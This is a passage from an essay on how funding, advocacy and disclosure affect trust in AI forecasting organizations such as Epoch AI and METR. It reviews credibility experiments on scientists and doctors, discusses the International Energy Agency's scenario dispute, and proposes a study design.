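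| Funding | OpenAI, after a pilot funded by the investor Nat Friedman | Schmidt Sciences, plus sales of access to the verifiers |
| What OpenAI received | The problems and most of the solutions | Access to the verifiers |
| What other AI companies can get | The commissioned problems, only with OpenAI's written permission | The same access, if they pay |
| When the public learned of OpenAI's role | December 2024 for its support, January 2025 for its ownership and access | At launch, in July 2026 |

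At launch, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access. It can presumably use the verifiers to check a model's attempts during development, which gives it an advantage over companies that haven't paid. But a company can get credit for a solution without buying access. In August 2026, an Anthropic researcher reported that three people and Claude had solved one of the problems, and Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI on its *FrontierMath* page.

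The terms of another 2026 project, a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI, are less clear. Epoch AI lists it without explaining what the audit covered or what OpenAI received. Since Epoch AI has promised to disclose sponsorship and data access, it should publish at least a short description.

### Do scientists lose credibility by taking a position?

The FrontierMath case shows that hidden funding can reduce trust in an organization, but not what would have happened if Epoch AI had openly taken a side. The closest evidence comes from experiments about scientists, mostly in climate research.

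The best-known study, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher and colleagues, 2017), found little harm. It tested six Facebook posts by a fictional scientist. According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 American adults each read one post by "Dave Wilson", described as either a climate scientist or a television station's chief meteorologist. In the post, he reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, gave the pros and cons of different proposals, made a general call for action, endorsed limits on emissions from coal plants, or endorsed building more nuclear plants. Only the call for nuclear plants lowered his credibility.

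The study was too small to rule out modest harm. If the participants were evenly divided, about 206 people read each post. Comparing two groups of that size gives a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 or 0.15.

A newer study, *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), did find effects of about that size. Each participant rated two scientists, only one of whom was an activist, which makes small effects easier to detect because the two ratings come from the same person. In the first experiment, 491 Americans rated a scientist who went to rallies as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures and talked to the media, but they found both equally persuasive. In the second, 636 participants also rated a scientist who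 engaged in civil disobedience worse than one who only taught and did research, and their trust in the scientist's field fell.

The researchers planned the second experiment around an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which they took from the first. If the differences between people's two ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of participants would rate the activist lower and 44% higher. That is a real loss of trust, but a scientist with something important to say might reasonably accept it.

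The first experiment may also overstate how much activism itself reduces trust. The activist in it told participants that there was no strong divide between their research and their activism, and many people would trust a scientist less for that statement alone. An organization like METR could instead say that it wants to prevent catastrophe and explain how it keeps this aim from affecting its measurements. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to that.

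The largest losses of trust came from taking sides in party politics. Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read about the scientific journal *Nature* endorsing Joe Biden for president in 2020, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang analyzed the answers of the 3,885 who had said they preferred Biden or Donald Trump. The table gives the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations.

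| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| American scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| American scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

*Nature* gained almost no trust among supporters of the candidate it endorsed to offset what it lost among Trump supporters. Trust that the journal was well informed fell by about 0.27 standard deviations on average across everyone in the analysis, which understates the loss among Trump supporters. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccine effectiveness against new variants of the virus, 37% of Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion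 of the candidates.

### Why the results differ

The experiments tested very different kinds of side-taking. Describing a danger or calling for unspecified action is mild, while endorsing a candidate puts the speaker at odds with about half the country. Endorsing a particular policy is in between, and its effect on trust depends on the policy. In Beall, Myers and colleagues' *Controversy matters*, scientists gave information or recommended solutions on flu, marijuana, climate change and severe weather. Advocacy raised their credibility in some cases and lowered it in another. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by suggesting education campaigns, but lost that advantage when they also recommended regulations and mandates.

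The effect on trust may depend mostly on whether the audience agrees with the side taken. In an American survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 51% of adults thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates, with support at 67% among Democrats and only 35% among Republicans. A worldwide survey of 71,922 people, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, found that in most countries most people want scientists to be more involved in policymaking. But people can support this in the abstract and still trust scientists less after hearing what they say.

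In Zhang's experiment, the endorsement did two to three times as much damage among Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* would endorse anyone as among those who were sure it had. People who expect a source to take sides have already allowed for it. This is encouraging for METR and the AI Futures Project, whose readers can look up their aims before reading their estimates. Epoch AI has more to lose from a surprise because it tells people it has no agenda.

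However, two online experiments in *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) found preliminary evidence that scientists can lose credibility by acknowledging their values. The effect depended on whether the reader shared those values, whether the scientist's conclusion went against them, and whether the scientist was recommending a policy or only assessing evidence. A worried forecaster who reports slow progress might therefore gain credibility by admitting to being worried.

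The most important comparison for the dispute over Epoch AI is between a scientist who takes a side and one who doesn't, but some studies don't allow that comparison. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, surveyed 2,856 Americans about scientists and climate protests and found no evidence that a scientist who joined a protest was seen as less credible than one who only endorsed it. Both scientists had taken a side, though, and the participants who read about a protest without any scientist had no scientist to rate.

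On this evidence, an AI forecasting organization could probably say it worries about catastrophe without losing much trust. Recommending a particular law would be riskier, especially once one party had adopted it, and endorsing a candidate would be foolish. The risk of taking a position on accelerating AI is harder to judge. Few people have a firm opinion on whether AI should arrive sooner, so a position may reduce trust only a little today, but it could reduce trust as much as the call for nuclear plants did, or more, if the parties divide over it.

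### Does disclosing the funding help?

Epoch AI's promise to disclose industry money relies on people using the information sensibly. Researchers have studied this mainly in doctors. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave American internists summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the trial and the disclosed source of funding. The 269 participants each read about trials of three drugs, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012).

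The doctors recognized which trials were better, but they had less confidence in industry-funded trials of any quality. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had. Doctors therefore trusted well-run industry trials less than the trials' methods warranted. But the Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues gives them good reason to be suspicious of industry funding even when the methods look sound.

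Later studies found much weaker effects. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 395 Dutch psychiatrists. A trial scored 4.64 out of 10 for credibility when its summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence of a large effect on confidence.

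One likely reason is that the American doctors knew the study was about funding and the Dutch psychiatrists didn't. When asked directly, the psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at 8 out of 10 on average, but they didn't apply this belief to the summary they read. People reading a chart of AI progress probably behave more like the psychiatrists, so they may not notice a line about funding at the bottom of the page until a journalist or critic points it out.

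An honest organization therefore has good reason to disclose. Disclosure reduces trust little when readers barely notice it, and it protects the organization from being accused of concealment if they notice later. However, none of these experiments tested a late disclosure like the one in the FrontierMath case. Disclosure also can't replace better contracts, because OpenAI would still have had the problems and solutions if Epoch AI had announced the deal on the first day.

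### The International Energy Agency

Experiments measure how people react to a few paragraphs, usually within minutes of reading them. The International Energy Agency (IEA) shows what can happen over several years to an institution whose projections governments and companies use. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, and the United States is its most powerful member.

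In its annual outlook for 2020, the IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario, which projected energy use assuming governments adopted no new policies. In May 2021 it published *Net Zero by 2050*, which worked backward from the goal of net-zero emissions by that year. The report found that if the world was to meet this goal, it would need no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. Many campaigners and journalists treated this conditional finding as a call to stop drilling.

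Critics in the oil industry and the Republican Party accused the IEA of advocacy. In 2024 two senior Republicans in Congress, John Barrasso and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote that it had become an "energy transition cheerleader" and was discouraging investment in oil and gas. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would either reform the agency or leave it. That November the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which oil demand keeps growing to about 113 million barrels a day in 2050. It also kept its net-zero scenario and one that assumes governments carry out announced policies, in which demand peaks around 2030.

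The critics' complaint about the choice of scenarios was reasonable. A net-zero pathway shows what it would take to reach a goal, but someone planning a pipeline also needs to know what will happen if the world misses it. Dropping the scenario with the least climate policy made that harder to see, and leaving out such information can be a way for an organization to take a side.

But Wright also objected to the IEA's projection that oil demand would soon stop growing. That projection didn't assume the world would reach net zero, and the IEA could have made it without any view on climate policy. If it was too low, the right response was to point out the mistake. Threatening to leave put pressure on the agency whether or not the projection was wrong.

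Environmental groups had also attacked the IEA before 2021, complaining that it underestimated solar power and gave too little attention to scenarios that would limit warming. They trusted it more when its work began to support their aims, while the oil industry trusted it less. Advocacy probably made the IEA easier to attack, but much of the anger was about its conclusions, and strict neutrality wouldn't have prevented that.

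The restored scenario is useful, and publishing several scenarios lets readers compare assumptions. But the IEA restored it after a threat from Washington, which gives people who distrust the Trump administration a reason to wonder whether the agency acted on the merits. The IEA could have avoided much of this suspicion by never dropping the scenario.

An AI forecasting organization could face the same problem with a dominant donor or client. Suppose Coefficient Giving complained that Epoch AI's forecasts were too complacent, and Epoch AI then published a more alarming scenario. Even if the scenario were sound, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the complaint had prompted it. Epoch AI could protect itself by deciding in advance which scenarios it will always include and by publishing any funder's request to change them.

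### Attacks on forecasts because of who paid for them

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because of who funds them. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI safety researchers are paid to be "doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. The criticism has some merit, because a safety group could lose funding if it concluded that there was nothing to worry about. The same criticism applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies.

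Political attacks in 2025 used somewhat different arguments. In August David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the doomers had been wrong to predict a rapid takeoff, because competing companies' models were advancing side by side. Checking whether a prediction came true is a fair way to judge forecasters. In October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favor it over its rivals. That argument was about motive, and critics could make it just as easily against a nonprofit whose donors want stricter rules.

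Safety funding can also make people trust an organization more. Several participants in the FrontierMath dispute were upset that Epoch AI had taken OpenAI's money because they had thought of Epoch as an organization concerned with existential risk. They saw its safety funding as a reason to trust it. METR's refusal of payments from AI companies reassures the same kind of reader, but it doesn't answer Andreessen's criticism. A group that turns down industry money to prove its independence usually depends more on donors who share its worries.

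How much should a reader discount a forecast because of its funding? Suppose she is unsure when advanced AI will arrive and combines her own estimate with a published one. If the possible errors are independent and follow bell curves, the weight she should give to the published forecast is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+\beta^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of her own estimate, $\sigma$ is that of the forecast's ordinary errors, and $\beta$ measures how unsure she is about the forecaster's slant. With invented figures of 10 years for $\tau$ and 5 for $\sigma$, a forecast whose slant she knows gets a weight of 0.8. If she has no idea of the slant and sets $\beta$ at 10 years, the weight falls to about 0.44.

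A slant does less harm if it is predictable. If a reader knows that a group always predicts AI advances two years too early, she can add the two years back and use the forecast almost as if it were neutral. Claiming to be neutral doesn't help an organization if she suspects it of leaning but can't tell in which direction. In practice, nobody knows how large a safety group's slant is, or whether it has one, so a reader who learns who paid for a forecast usually has reason to be careful but doesn't know how to correct the number.

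Checking the work is better when it's possible. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then all future doublings together take

$$D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10D$$

months. If the first takes 4 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The curve therefore guarantees a dramatic result soon. The AI Futures Project's forecasters replied in public and accepted some of the criticism. A reader can follow this argument without knowing anything about their donors, and it would be equally good if the oil industry had paid for the model.

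Most readers don't have time to check estimates themselves, and some estimates depend on data they can't see. A forecaster's funding is then a sensible reason to look for a second opinion, preferably from someone with different donors, but not to assume the forecast is wrong.

### How to measure trust in AI forecasters

No published study appears to have tested whether taking a side affects trust in AI forecasting organizations. The experiments on scientists are only a partial substitute. Most people have heard of climate scientists and already have opinions about them, but few have heard of METR. Epoch AI's most important readers also differ from the general public. A government adviser who uses its data every week may care much more about its methods than its mission.

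An experiment could test whether taking a side reduces trust. Participants would first estimate when AI will be able to do some task, such as a month of a software engineer's work. Each would then see one of two forecasts, one of fast progress and one of slow, randomly attributed to an organization that says it is neutral about acceleration, one that wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe, or one that wants AI sooner. Participants would then give a new estimate, and the researchers would measure how far it had moved toward the forecast. Someone who began at 2040, saw a forecast of 2030 and changed their estimate to 2035 would have moved halfway. This is a better measure than asking people whether they trust an organization, because it shows whether the forecast changed what they believe.

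The experiment should also vary when people learn about the funding. One group would be told before seeing the forecast that an AI company had paid for it, another would be told afterward, and a third would never be told. If late disclosure made the second group move back toward its original estimates by much more than early disclosure had reduced the first group's shift toward the forecast, that would show that concealment reduces trust beyond the effect of the funding itself. The experiment should be repeated with safety donors as the funders, since Epoch AI's critics and Andreessen disagree about whether safety donors' money makes a forecast more trustworthy.

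To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 700 people in each of the two groups. They could afford to recruit that many members of the public, but too few legislators or senior AI researchers would be willing to take part. For them, a smaller study could look for larger effects, or have each person judge several forecasts from different organizations. The participants should include people who think AI is overhyped, people who fear it and people who want it sooner. The results should be reported separately for each of these views, because an average could hide a split like the one Zhang found.
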